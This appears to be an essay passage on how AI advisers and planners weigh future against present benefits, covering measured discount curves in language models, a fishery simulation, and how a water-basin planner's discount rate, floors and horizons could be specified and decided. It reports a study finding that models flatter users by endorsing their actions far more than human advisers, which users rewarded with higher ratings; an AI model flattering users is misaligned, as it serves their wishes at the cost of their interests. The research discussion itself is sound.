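Suppose someone asks for a resignation letter at one in the morning, having said earlier that they need six more months of salary to buy a flat. Under either document, the assistant would probably mention the flat and then write the letter. The documents differ more when the user hasn't stated any goal. The Model Spec's rule starts from what the user is trying to achieve, so it gives the assistant little basis for raising a concern. The broader idea of flourishing could give Claude a reason to ask whether the letter might wait until morning. That protects the user better against a passing impulse, but it also gives the assistant more room to be wrong about what is good for them. Neither document specifies how to weigh a later benefit against a present wish, so the model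 has to judge each case.

People like agreeable advice, so the temptation to please them is strong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then had people discuss personal conflicts with either an agreeable model or a less agreeable one. Those who used the agreeable model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions, not what later happened to the relationships. But if those intentions predict behavior, training an assistant on ratings or return visits would reward advice that serves its users worse.

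## The time preferences language models show when they advise

The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic leave it to the model to weigh a later benefit against a present wish, so its advice partly reflects whatever time preferences it acquired in training. Researchers have tried to measure those preferences with a method economists use on people. They repeatedly ask the model to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, then look for a rule that would explain its choices.

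### How choices become a discount curve

Suppose someone would take $1,000 today over $1,200 in a year but would wait for $1,300. The researcher asks about amounts in between to find the one the person values as much as $1,000 today, say $1,250. A dollar in a year then has a weight of 1,000/1,250, or 0.8. The researcher repeats this for other delays and fits a formula to the weights.

An exponential curve uses the weights of the present-value formula, 1/(1 + r)^t, with a constant rate r. A hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly:

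weight = 1 / (1 + kt)

A higher k means more impatience. If the weight at one year is 0.8, r is 25% and k is 0.25 per year, and the two curves then run as follows:

| Delay | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 year | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 years | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 10 years | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 50 years | 0.00001 | 0.07 |

The hyperbolic and exponential discount curves are nearly identical over a few months, but after fifty years they differ by a factor of about 5,000. The hyperbola's yearly discount rate starts at 25%, falls to about 7% after ten years and is below 2% after fifty.

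A discount rate that falls with delay can reverse a person's choice, which a constant, exponential rate never does. With a hyperbolic k of 0.25 per year, $120 in a year is worth $96 today, so the person takes $100 now. If both payments are five years further off, the $100 is worth $44 and the $120 is worth $48, so the person plans to wait. A user who decides at noon to go to sleep at eleven, then watches videos at eleven instead, shows the same present bias.

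### Early results, and models that follow instructions about time

In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people in choices between money now and money later. By early 2025, researchers were also studying how the weight models give to money declines with delay. They had GPT-4o choose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 one to sixty months later. A hyperbolic curve closely fit the weights implied by its choices, while an exponential curve did not. In larger models, the hyperbolic curve generally fit better and the exponential curve worse.

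Although a hyperbola keeps some weight on distant dates, the results don't show that larger models give the far future more weight. The choices stopped at five years, and the weight a hyperbola gives to a date depends on its discount parameter, k. With a k of 0.25 per year, year five gets a weight of 0.44, while with a k of 5 it gets 0.04. The comparison also excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so the remaining ones look more orderly than language models in general.

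Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether a sentence in the prompt could change how much weight a model gives to delayed money. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model at which question it would first switch to the later payment. They calculated the weight from that switching point. They then told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how far the weight moved. The list limited the weight to between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33.

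Only DeepSeek-reasoner and xAI's grok-3-mini, which both reason before they answer, came near that maximum. Some models, including GPT-4o, tended to discount more when told to be future-oriented. Google's gemma-3-27b and the larger grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered identical questions inconsistently. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also became more patient when told to play a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a national disaster. When told to answer as an AI, they leaned towards the future. No model changed its answers according to whether the person it was playing lived in Iran, Europe or the United States.

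Mazyaki and colleagues call this measure manipulability and treat it as desirable, because an assistant should be able to adopt the different goals of the people it serves. The same flexibility would let a shopping company make its assistant impatient with one line in the prompt. A low score shows only that the instruction made no difference, not whether the model is patient or impatient.

The list also stopped at a weight of 0.95. If that weight refers to the four-week offer, it corresponds to a discount rate of about 95% a year, so a model that would wait for a 2% annual return would have given the same answers as one that required 90%.

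### Consistency without patience

Two papers from January 2026 are more concerned with whether a model's choices fit together than with how patient it is. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, included a question that tests for hyperbolic reversals among sixteen taken from psychology and asked it 100 times of each model. Among the four leading models they tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, the results were:

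| Model | Constant-rate answers | Typical human reversals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 93 |

GPT-4 can be less patient than people and still more consistent, just as somebody who discounts at a steady 100% a year is very impatient but never reverses a plan. The near-unanimous answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because asking one question 100 times shows how reliably a model repeats its answer but gives little evidence of how it would answer for other sums and delays.

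Newer and larger models generally gave more human-like answers to the six questions about preferences, only one of which concerned time. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, their answers became more rational. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback partly explains the more human-like answers. Telling the models to answer as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers about preferences by only about four percentage points.

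Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a stranger problem. They varied the delay up to 180 days, along with the premium for waiting, and then estimated how likely the model was to wait:

chance of waiting = σ(b₀ + b_d × delay + b_p × premium)

A model that discounts normally is less likely to wait when the delay is longer and more likely to wait when the premium for waiting is larger. The premium that gives it a 50% chance of waiting should therefore grow with the delay. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, that premium shrank as the delay grew, which no positive discount rate, exponential or hyperbolic, can describe. An investor with the same pattern might want $110 in two weeks to give up $100 now, but accept $104 in six months.

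The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, though it discounted weakly over short delays. Most of the other models didn't show it, including several that reasoned before answering. Reasoning had made models more consistent on Tak and colleagues' general tests of rational choice and had brought Qwen3-4B's gambling decisions almost exactly into line with expected value, but a model that handles risk well evidently won't always handle delays well.

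### Twenty-seven questions and a finer search

In June 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models a standard questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience. It consists of 27 choices between money today and more money after a delay, and its scoring finds the k that best explains the answers. Here k is per day, and the last column shows what the fitted curve implies:

| Respondent | k | Value today of $100 in 90 days |
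|---|---|---|
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | $31 |
| Comparison group | 0.013 | $46 |
| Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user | 0.0041 | $73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $82 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $87 |

The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of the human comparison group. The threefold difference came from a model playing the role of someone with an addiction. Without that role, the models' rates were about five to eight times lower.

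A k of 0.0016 per day is "patient" only in a relative sense. It makes $100 in a year worth $63 today, a 58% discount rate over that year, which most economists would consider far too high for evaluating a flood wall.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then kept the same immediate sums and delays but varied the later payment, up to twenty times the immediate sum, to find where the model's choice switched. Qwen3-4B's choice switched on 26 of the 27 questions, and the median k was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human figure. The model was therefore more patient than people on the questionnaire but less patient on this test.

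Asking Qwen3-4B to reason in writing reduced the number of questions on which it had a switching point to only 10, because it often kept choosing the immediate money however much the later payment grew. It took $31 today over $620 in a week, having cited inflation as a reason not to wait at a lower offer in the same series. When it played a heroin user, its written reasoning sometimes favored the money today, but its final answer was to wait. In one case it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, and gave almost the same explanation both times.

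Qwen3-8B erred in the opposite direction. In the same role, it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately and described the wait as practice in impulse control. It seems to have been acting out a recovering patient rather than valuing money over time.

### When the later money would miss the deadline

The study's investment test, with $20,000 in six months against a larger sum in ten years, has a right answer whenever a deadline of one to five years rules out the later payment. Each of the 30 models answered 960 versions, which varied the deadline, the later sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000), the order and labels of the options, and the description of who was deciding. For four of them, the share of answers that picked the ten-year option was:

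| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

For deadlines of one to five years, the coherent share is zero. The 50% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 comes from almost always choosing whichever option appears first, rather than from indecision. With a two-year deadline, swapping the order changed its answer in every pair of prompts. The size of the later sum made almost no difference.

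The model's internal activity encoded the deadline, but that was not enough to make the model use it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters in that activity. Just before the model answered, these clusters collapsed into a simple choice between sooner and later.

The frontier models were 95% to 100% coherent, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models followed a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early money", instead of working out which payment could arrive in time. The table alone can't show this, because a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at exactly ten years. Their better evidence is that the smaller Claude models began to choose by the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time. A cleaner test would move the later payment to year four and set the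 deadline at year five. A model following the crude rule would still take the early money, although both payments would arrive in time.

Averages can hide the same dependence on order when there is no deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time it came second but only 23% of the time when it came first, which averages to 62% and looks like mild patience. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 leaned towards the later money in either order. GPT-5.4 also responded to the amount, taking the later option about 63% of the time at $100,000 and every time at $300,000, as an investor with a stable discount rate might.

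### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 are three years apart, and even Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B behave differently. But the same model also gives incompatible results on different tests, which a change of generation can't explain.

When no deadline applied, Qwen3-4B chose more patiently in the investment test than its questionnaire score predicts. With a k of 0.0025 per day, $20,000 in six months should be worth as much as about $139,000 in ten years, so the model should turn down $100,000 in ten years. It accepted the $100,000 in 97% of cases. The median k from the finer search fits this result even less well, since it predicts that the model would require about $311,000.

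People are also inconsistent across tests, and they usually discount large sums less steeply than small ones. The questionnaire offers tens of dollars and the investment test tens of thousands, so part of the gap between the two may reflect the same tendency. The difference in sums can't explain the result of the finer search, which used the same immediate sums and delays as the questionnaire.

The scoring method also contributes. The questionnaire yields a k for almost any pattern of answers. Qwen3-4B's k fitted 24 of its 27 answers, and anyone who saw only that k would have concluded that the model was patient. Tak and colleagues estimated the effect of delay separately from the effect of the premium, so they could see that delay affected a model of the same name in the wrong direction.

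It is also unclear whose preference these tests measure. A language model has no expenses and can't spend the money offered, so it has to simulate the choice of someone who can, or repeat what people usually write about such choices. Published psychology experiments are probably in the training text, so a model may reproduce the usual answers to familiar questions. This would explain why a model can give sensible answers to a questionnaire but stop doing so when someone changes the amounts.

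Most of the experiments test what the model would choose for itself, not what it would recommend to a user. In the investment test, coherence rose for most models when a committee was deciding and fell when the prompt described a personal choice. A developer who wants to know how an assistant advises people about pensions should therefore test it on requests for pension advice, since a low k on someone else's questionnaire is weak evidence of how it will advise them.

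A model's time preference can also change when the question stays the same. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which multiplied its relative odds of choosing a long-term answer by about 3.4. Adding the pattern somewhat more strongly damaged the quality of the model's writing. They regard this as a first step towards explicit control, which seems more promising than hoping that training happens to produce a suitable discount rate.

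### From money to future people and fish

Even stable choices about money wouldn't show how a model weighs future lives. A model with zero pure time preference may still choose $100 now over $104 in a year, because $100 invested at 5% would grow to $105.

Extending a fitted curve over centuries is a worse mistake. With a k of 0.0016 per day, the later residents' 300 units in the dump example would count as about 2.5, and an adviser would recommend leaving the dump alone. But the k comes from choices about small sums paid to one person over days and months, so it contains no information about how to weigh the welfare of strangers in two hundred years or of a puffin colony.

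Experiments with shared resources give some evidence of how language models weigh present gains against later ones. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they can talk to each other and decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tonnes between them every month without depleting it. Most of the models tested let the stock collapse, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Asking the agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did improved their chances considerably. A reproduction in 2025 found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without this hint, while smaller ones failed without it.

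Impatience is an unlikely explanation for why the agents emptied the lake. If all five share equally, each can take 20 tonnes once or 10 tonnes every month. Over a long run, the monthly catch is better for any agent with a monthly discount factor above 0.5, meaning one that values fish next month more than half as much as fish now. The agents more likely miscalculated how the stock would recover, or expected the others to overfish. Even an agent with no time preference would have reason to fish hard if it thought the lake would be empty next month anyway.

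The hint's success fits this explanation, since the hint concerned what other agents would do, not how much next month matters. GovSim therefore tests cooperation and foresight more than discounting. Its agents also value fish as catch, so a group that keeps the stock healthy may just be protecting its own supply.

### What AI does to people's own patience

An assistant could change how people treat the future even if its advice were neutral about time. Mazyaki and colleagues report that a 2024 paper by Li and Yin, on how AI affects people's perception of time, found that AI makes people more impatient when they make decisions. If the effect comes from dealing with a computer rather than from its recommendations, a developer couldn't remove it by giving the model a lower discount rate.

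A modest change in a user's hyperbolic discount rate, k, could alter a decision. Suppose a user with a k of 0.009 per day is choosing between $100 today and $130 in thirty days. The later payment is worth about $102 to them now, so they wait. If using the assistant raises their k to 0.013, the same payment is worth about $94 and they take the $100. This could happen even if the assistant described both options fairly and recommended neither.

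Researchers could separate the two effects by varying whether the advice favours waiting, and telling half the people who receive each version that it came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI. They would also need to follow real decisions for some time, because someone who feels impatient just after a quick exchange with a chatbot may no longer feel that way when they fill in a pension form.

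## Writing the weighting down, and who decides it

If developers don't want an adviser to use whatever time preference it happened to acquire in training, they can write the weighting down. Besides a discount rate, such as 2% a year, they need to specify whose welfare the adviser discounts, how far into the future it counts welfare, and which losses it must never recommend.

### What a specification states

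Suppose a regional authority uses an AI planner to manage a river basin and its aquifer, the water-bearing rock from which local farmers pump. A complete specification for this invented planner could read:

| Entry | Setting | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | Everyone who lives in the basin, now or later, equally | Legislature |
| Unit | Pounds at today's prices | Expert body |
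| Discount rate | 2%, from a δ of 0, an η of 1.25 and growth of 1.6% | Legislature for δ and η, expert body for growth |
| Horizon | 50 years, plus the value of the water left at the end | Expert body |
| Weights between benefits | £1 of wetland services counts the same as £1 of crops | Legislature |
| Floor | The river's summer flow stays above 2 cubic metres a second | Legislature |
| Uncertainty | Average the benefits over all the hydrologists' models; the floor must hold in 95% of them | Expert body for the models, legislature for the 95% |

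The planner compares two plans. Under Pump, farmers draw heavily on the aquifer and the basin gains £10 million a year for thirty years. Salt water then ruins the wells, and the gains stop. Under Refill, farmers take only what rain replaces, and the basin gains £5 million a year for good, of which £4 million comes from crops and £1 million from the wetland that the aquifer feeds. In millions of pounds at present value:

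| Rate | Pump | Refill | Larger total | Recommended with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 258 | 500 | Refill | Refill |
| 2% | 224 | 250 | Refill | Refill |
| 3% | 196 | 167 | Pump | Refill |

The plan with the larger total changes at a discount rate r of about 2.3%. Pump doubles the yearly gain for thirty years and gives up all gains afterwards, so the plans tie when the first thirty years account for exactly half the value of an endless stream. This happens when (1 + r)^30 = 2.

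At 3%, Pump has the larger total, but the planner still recommends Refill because Pump takes the river below the floor in 40% of the hydrologists' models. The floor then costs the basin about £29 million in present value. The authority should publish that figure, because it is what residents pay to keep the river flowing.

Other entries can change the advice as easily as the rate can. A planner who stopped counting after 50 years and ignored the water left in the ground would leave out a working aquifer worth £250 million in year 50, or £93 million today at 2%. Refill would then total 157 at a rate of 2% and 196 at 1%, and Pump would have the larger total at every rate, even zero. If the growth forecast rose from 1.6% to 2.4%, the rate would rise to 3% and Pump would have the larger total, even though nobody's view of fairness had changed. If the legislature then counted wetland services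 double, Refill would lead again, by 200 to 196. And if the floor had to hold only in the middle forecast, instead of in 95% of the models, Pump would meet it.

### Assumptions about people who don't exist yet

Halsband (2022), in *Sustainable AI and Intergenerational Justice*, argues that AI tools for environmental and climate policy contain assumptions of this kind, which are seldom visible. She accepts that older models without AI also discount the future, but argues that with machine learning, people may be unable to find out how the tool reached its result. She therefore wants people to be able to inspect and revise the discount rate, the time frame, and the tool's assumptions about what future people will want.

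The last of these is the easiest to miss because it may not look like an assumption. Halsband's example is a study that used machine learning to forecast Turkey's energy demand and emissions from transport up to 2050. Such a forecast has to assume how people will want to travel and what that will require. People usually emit carbon dioxide because they want to get somewhere or be warm, and they may later do those things in other ways. Halsband uses the term "intergenerational transfer bias" for the error of applying present preferences to people whose wishes or circumstances will differ.

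In the basin, a planner trained on past records would probably learn that people want a lot of water for crops and very little for swimming or watching birds. If residents in sixty years cared more about the wetland, Refill would be worth more than the planner calculated. Changing the discount rate could raise Refill's value, but it wouldn't correct the planner's estimate of what those residents want. Halsband suggests that when nobody can know what later people will want, it may be better to leave them a broad range of options. This also favours Refill, since later residents could still choose to pump a full aquifer dry but couldn't choose to fill a salty one.

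She turns her argument into a list of questions. Does the assessment extend more than about 20 years ahead? How was the discount rate set, and why? Who bears the costs, and does one group bear far too much? Do the cost estimates allow for spending now that makes later action cheaper? What preferences do the benefits assume? Is the environmental impact of running the AI in proportion to the good it does? An authority could answer most of these questions from the specification above, but would have to add the assumed preferences, which are only implicit in the entry for units. She doesn't ask about floors or about who may change the answers.

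Halsband offers no case in which a hidden rate changed a real decision, so her argument shows a risk but not how often the harm occurs. She also considers the objection that the standard is unfair to AI because governments don't meet it either. In March 2021, for example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the country's climate law inadequate because it pushed too much of the burden of cutting emissions onto people in the future. Halsband replies that disagreement about what we owe future people is itself a reason to disclose which view a tool assumes. That is a sound reason for disclosure, but disclosure doesn't give future residents a chance to object.

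### One total, several policies, or a maximum with floors

The simplest way to use a specification is to compute one discounted total for each plan and choose the largest. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) go further and define alignment this way for an AI that makes decisions for a society. Under their definition, the AI is aligned only if each of its actions maximises the expected discounted sum of social welfare from then on.

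They measure social welfare at each moment by a power mean of people's reported satisfaction:

W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + u_N^q)/N)^(1/q)

The number q sets how much the worst-off count. If two people report 1 and 9, their social welfare is 5 when q is 1 (the ordinary average), 3 when q approaches 0, and 1 when q falls towards minus infinity, where only the worst-off person matters. The discount factor γ weights each later moment.

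A single total has the advantage of letting the planner compare any two plans and always reach an answer. The strongest objection is that the answer may depend entirely on a number the definition leaves open. In the chemical dump example, an aligned adviser with a yearly γ of 0.99 would leave the dump alone and one with a γ of 0.995 would seal it, although both fully satisfy the definition.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer include γ to reflect the fact that people prefer immediate rewards, which is no reason to discount somebody else's welfare. The framework also assumes that the population and its preferences stay the same, which makes the sums possible but leaves out exactly the people and the uncertainty that concern Halsband. (Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that the assumption of fixed preferences is open to challenge.)

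They prove that an agent can come close to the best total if its model of society is accurate enough. But the condition becomes much stricter as γ rises. If the permitted shortfall is a fixed share of the possible range of total welfare, the largest permitted model error shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)⁴, where error is measured by a standard distance between probability forecasts. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the permitted error ten thousand times smaller. An engineer who wanted the guarantee would therefore have a technical reason to choose a lower γ, which gives future welfare less weight.

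#### Letting someone choose among policies

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues propose training policies for many values of γ in parallel and showing the results to the person who has to choose. Ordinarily, an engineer picks one value before training and hands over a single policy, so the user can't see what another value would have produced. One network can learn all the policies if it receives γ as an input, because experience gathered under one value also helps to train the others.

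They apply the same idea to quantities that are hard to estimate. A mining company can continue its usual work or put most of its workers into risky exploration, which might make it break its supply contracts. Breaking them would damage its reputation, but nobody can say exactly how much that would cost. Suppose the usual work earns 100, while exploration earns 160 but incurs a contractual penalty of 30. Exploration is better if the damage to reputation costs less than 30, and managers can discuss whether it does without agreeing on an exact figure.

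Showing the basin authority where the advice switches would also be useful. But the method leaves the decision to whoever uses the tool, who may gain from one of the answers. An authority under pressure from farmers could look for a policy that recommends Pump and adopt its γ afterwards, as if on principle. This problem is much more serious for the basin than for the mine, because the mine's managers answer to owners who will still be there when the reputation suffers.

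Whoever chooses the range of values also keeps a good deal of control. With yearly steps, γ values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 correspond to rates of about 11%, 5% and 3%. All three policies would favour Pump, so the authority might conclude that the choice of rate made no difference. Adding 0.98 (about 2%) would reveal the switch. The paper proposes the method but doesn't test it on people, so it gives no evidence that users would understand what they were choosing.

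#### Limits that no gain can override

Floors remove some plans before the planner compares totals. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use one to make an existing agent safer. Their method blocks an action unless, with high probability, the best course still available afterwards offers at least a minimum amount of welfare, ω. It can be applied without knowing how the agent chooses. Meeting this floor is a much weaker requirement than finding the best policy.

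But their floor applies to the discounted total, so it gives the distant future little protection. Suppose welfare is 1 every year and γ is 0.99, which gives a total of 100. An action that reduces welfare to zero from year 200 onwards still leaves a total of about 87, which passes if ω is 80. The basin's floor applies to the river in each year separately, so a dry river in year 200 violates it just as a dry river next summer does.

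The strongest objection to floors is that they rule out even the smallest breach, whatever the gain, and give no weight to differences above the limit. A floor would rule out Pump even if it paid a hundred times as much and left the river slightly too low for only one summer. Vamplew and colleagues make this point about the mining company, whose managers might reasonably break a contract for a large enough gain. Above the limit, a planner that counts only money will recommend a third plan that leaves the river just above 2 cubic metres a second, if that plan earns a little more than Refill.

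Floors can also conflict. In a severe drought, the authority may be unable to keep both the river above its limit and the taps running. When Berdoz and Wattenhofer's method can't certify any action, the agent stops operating, which happens more often if the model of society is poor. A water authority can't stop, so its specification needs an order of priority, for instance drinking water first and the river second, and the name of a person to call.

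For the basin, the authority's best option seems to be setting floors for the few irreversible losses, using a discounted total for everything else, and stating the discount rate at which that total would favour the other plan. Having only a few floors reduces the damage if someone sets them slightly wrong.

### When the people who decide have different rates

A board or a parliament has to combine the views of members who disagree about the discount rate. The obvious method is to value each plan at every member's rate and average the results. Suppose one member discounts at 1% and another at 7%, and they count equally. They can have 100 now or 170 in twenty years:

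| | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 170 in 20 years | 139 | 44 | 92 |
| 100 in 50 years | 61 | 3 | 32 |
| 170 in 70 years | 85 | 1 | 43 |

The group takes the 100 now, but it prefers the 170 if both payments are fifty years further off. It reverses even though the patient member always prefers the 170 and the impatient member always prefers the 100. The impatient member hardly cares about anything fifty years away, so the group's average depends almost entirely on the patient member's preference. When the fifty years have passed and the group averages again, the two members count equally and the group takes the 100.

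Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if people agree on how good each year is but discount future years at different constant rates, any weighted average of their valuations is present-biased. If their yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is exactly hyperbolic. This suggests another possible reason for the hyperbolic curves that researchers have fitted to language models. A model that learned from many consistent people with different rates could reproduce a mixture of their valuations that matches no individual's.

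The same averaging makes an uncertain discount rate decline over time. Evidence about growth can gradually show which rate was right, but fifty years of evidence won't settle a disagreement about how much later people matter.

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem shows that, under three conditions, a rule can avoid the reversal only by following the discount factor of a single member. They call such rules dictatorial. The conditions are that the rule gives smooth numerical values to plans, ranks one plan above another whenever all members do, and keeps the same ranking when both plans are delayed equally.

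If the board averaged its two members' discount rates instead of their valuations, it would use 4% and never reverse itself, but it could reject a project that both members support. Suppose a project brings a gain of 24 now, a loss of 100 in twenty years and a gain of 90 in forty. It is worth about +2.5 at one member's rate of 1% and about +4.2 at the other's 7%, but −2.9 at 4%.

Majority votes between plans have a different problem. Suppose three members multiply a benefit by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for each generation of delay, and vote on these plans:

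| Plan | Value at 0.2 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 now and 10 in two generations | 2.4 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| B: 10 in one generation | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| C: 19 in two generations | 0.8 | 4.75 | 12.2 |

Plan A beats plan B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles are hard to avoid under any voting rule that respects unanimity and isn't dictatorial, unless the range of plans is very narrow.

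A board can escape the cycle by voting once on the rate instead of on each plan. If every member prefers rates closer to their own, the middle rate beats any other. The board then applies one member's rate to everybody, which makes that member a "dictator" in Jackson and Yariv's sense. The arrangement is less harsh than the term suggests, because the others chose the rate by vote and can vote again.

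Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, think the theorem proves less than its subtitle, *The Necessity of Time Inconsistency*, suggests. A group is time consistent if it later carries out what it planned. That doesn't require it to use the same rule afresh every year. It can keep its plans if each member's influence changes over time in proportion to

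starting weight × (yearly discount factor)^(years since the start)

In the example, the two members start with equal weights, but after fifty years the patient member has about 95% of the weight and the impatient one about 5%. The group then values the 170 at about 134 and waits for it, as planned.

Whether that is fair depends on who the members are. Millner and Heal imagine sixty-year-old twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who starts afresh with equal weights would take some of Bertha's money and give it to Ada, which most people would think unfair. Ada has already spent her share, so it seems right that the planner shouldn't give her more. Their other example is a country with an oil field large enough to last for generations. Citizens in each generation disagree about how fast to extract the oil, and each generation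 will decide for itself, whatever an earlier one planned. A fresh start every generation is more plausible there as a description of what will happen.

The distinction also affects how to read the laboratory evidence. In experiments by Jackson and Yariv, people chose payments for a group whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the people choosing were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal object that the participants made single choices and never had to revisit an earlier plan. The results show that delaying both options changed how participants ranked them, but not that anyone would have abandoned a plan.

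A basin authority is more like the oil field than the twins, so its specification should state the date from which the planner counts delay and whether a new board restarts the count. Otherwise a board could promise to refill the aquifer in thirty years, and its successors could run the same averaging software and pump water out instead.

### Who could decide

The user is the natural person to choose the weighting if the gains and losses both fall on them, subject to the worries about midnight choices, but not if others bear the loss. For example, a farmer who asks the basin planner for advice shouldn't choose the weighting for the people downstream.

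The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the system, usually decides the weighting by default because it writes the code. According to *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy*, whoever defines the reward favours some interests over others, whoever decides which rewards and environments are possible controls the agenda, and whoever defines the states and actions influences what everybody else takes for granted. One of the paper's examples is a program that learns how to keep the world within safe environmental limits. Its only policy options are a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and the protection of nature, and its model of the world includes only carbon in the air, economic output and a stock of renewable resources. It therefore can't recommend any other policy or take inequality into account.

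In the basin, if the list of plans has only Pump and Refill, no discount rate could make the planner recommend paying farmers to grow crops that need less water. The specification should therefore also include the list of plans and a way for outsiders to add to it.

The paper argues that relying on a company's platform moves power away from elected bodies even if they keep the final say, because they choose among options that somebody else defined. It also warns that blame could be hard to assign. If a fish stock collapses after a learned policy sets the quotas, a court may have to ask whether the developer could have foreseen it, and the developer can point to outside influences on what the program learned. A written specification would help because the developer would at least have to explain any departure from it. The paper itself proposes involving affected communities in defining the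 problem, keeping software and training records open, and working out legal responsibility in advance. All this is reasoning about a technology that environmental agencies had hardly begun to use in 2022, so the paper can't show how often power actually moves.

Expert bodies are better placed to estimate growth, damage and the behaviour of aquifers. They also change their minds for reasons they can publish, as the reviewers of Britain's discount rate did. But δ, η and the floors are largely judgements about what people owe each other, and training in economics gives no special authority over those. Surveys don't easily settle them either, because people disagree. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses building an AI's preferences from what people say they want. He cites a study that collected 40 million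 decisions about whom a self-driving car should save, from people in some 200 countries and territories. The study found some agreement and large differences between cultures, and Hauser sees no clear way to combine them. Jackson and Yariv's theorem makes this difficulty precise for discount rates.

Hauser also considers giving an AI a moral standard that doesn't depend on surveys, so that it could serve humanity's long-term interests better than self-serving people do. Such an AI might well give future people more weight than any electorate would. But somebody would still have to choose the standard, and calling the machine impartial would make that choice harder to challenge.

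Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, study a group whose preferences change in response to a planner's decisions, and show how far a long-run planner could depart from what people want now. Suppose every resident rates Pump 10 and Refill 8 for the coming decade, but in the following decade would get 2 after pumping and 9 after refilling. At any discount factor above about 0.29 a decade, Refill has the higher total, so the planner chooses it against everyone's present wishes. Kulkarni and Neth think this is right when the aim is long-run welfare, whereas earlier work by Parkes and Procaccia held that an organisation should never choose what all its members currently like less. Kulkarni and Neth leave the choice of discount factor open, but the higher it is, the more often the planner will overrule a unanimous group.

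A planner with that power needs permission, most plausibly from a legislature. A legislature can impose burdens on people who disagree, it has to debate in public, and voters can remove its members. But only living people vote, so it may set a high rate for the same reason the farmers would. Hauser suggests that AI mediators, which have helped citizens' assemblies find common ground on divisive issues, could also help older and younger generations agree. This may help where the generations overlap.

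Courts can supply some of the missing pressure, as the German case shows, but only if a constitution or statute gives them something to enforce. A floor on the river's flow is easier to enforce than a discount rate because a judge can compare it with a gauge reading. The legislature could also require that any change to δ or a floor apply only to projects proposed after the change. A majority that wanted a particular dam could still lower the standard for it, but only before anyone had proposed the dam.

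## Testing whether a system applies the weighting it claims

The basin authority's specification sets a discount rate of 2%, but a resident who reads it can't tell whether the planner uses that rate. An auditor can look for evidence in the stated rule, the code and training signal, and the system's behaviour.

The stated rule is what the operator has promised to follow, so an auditor needs it as the standard for judging the system. The auditor can also check the rule for gaps, such as a discount rate with no time horizon. But the rule is not evidence of what the software does, because an operator can publish a discount rate of 2% and use 4%.

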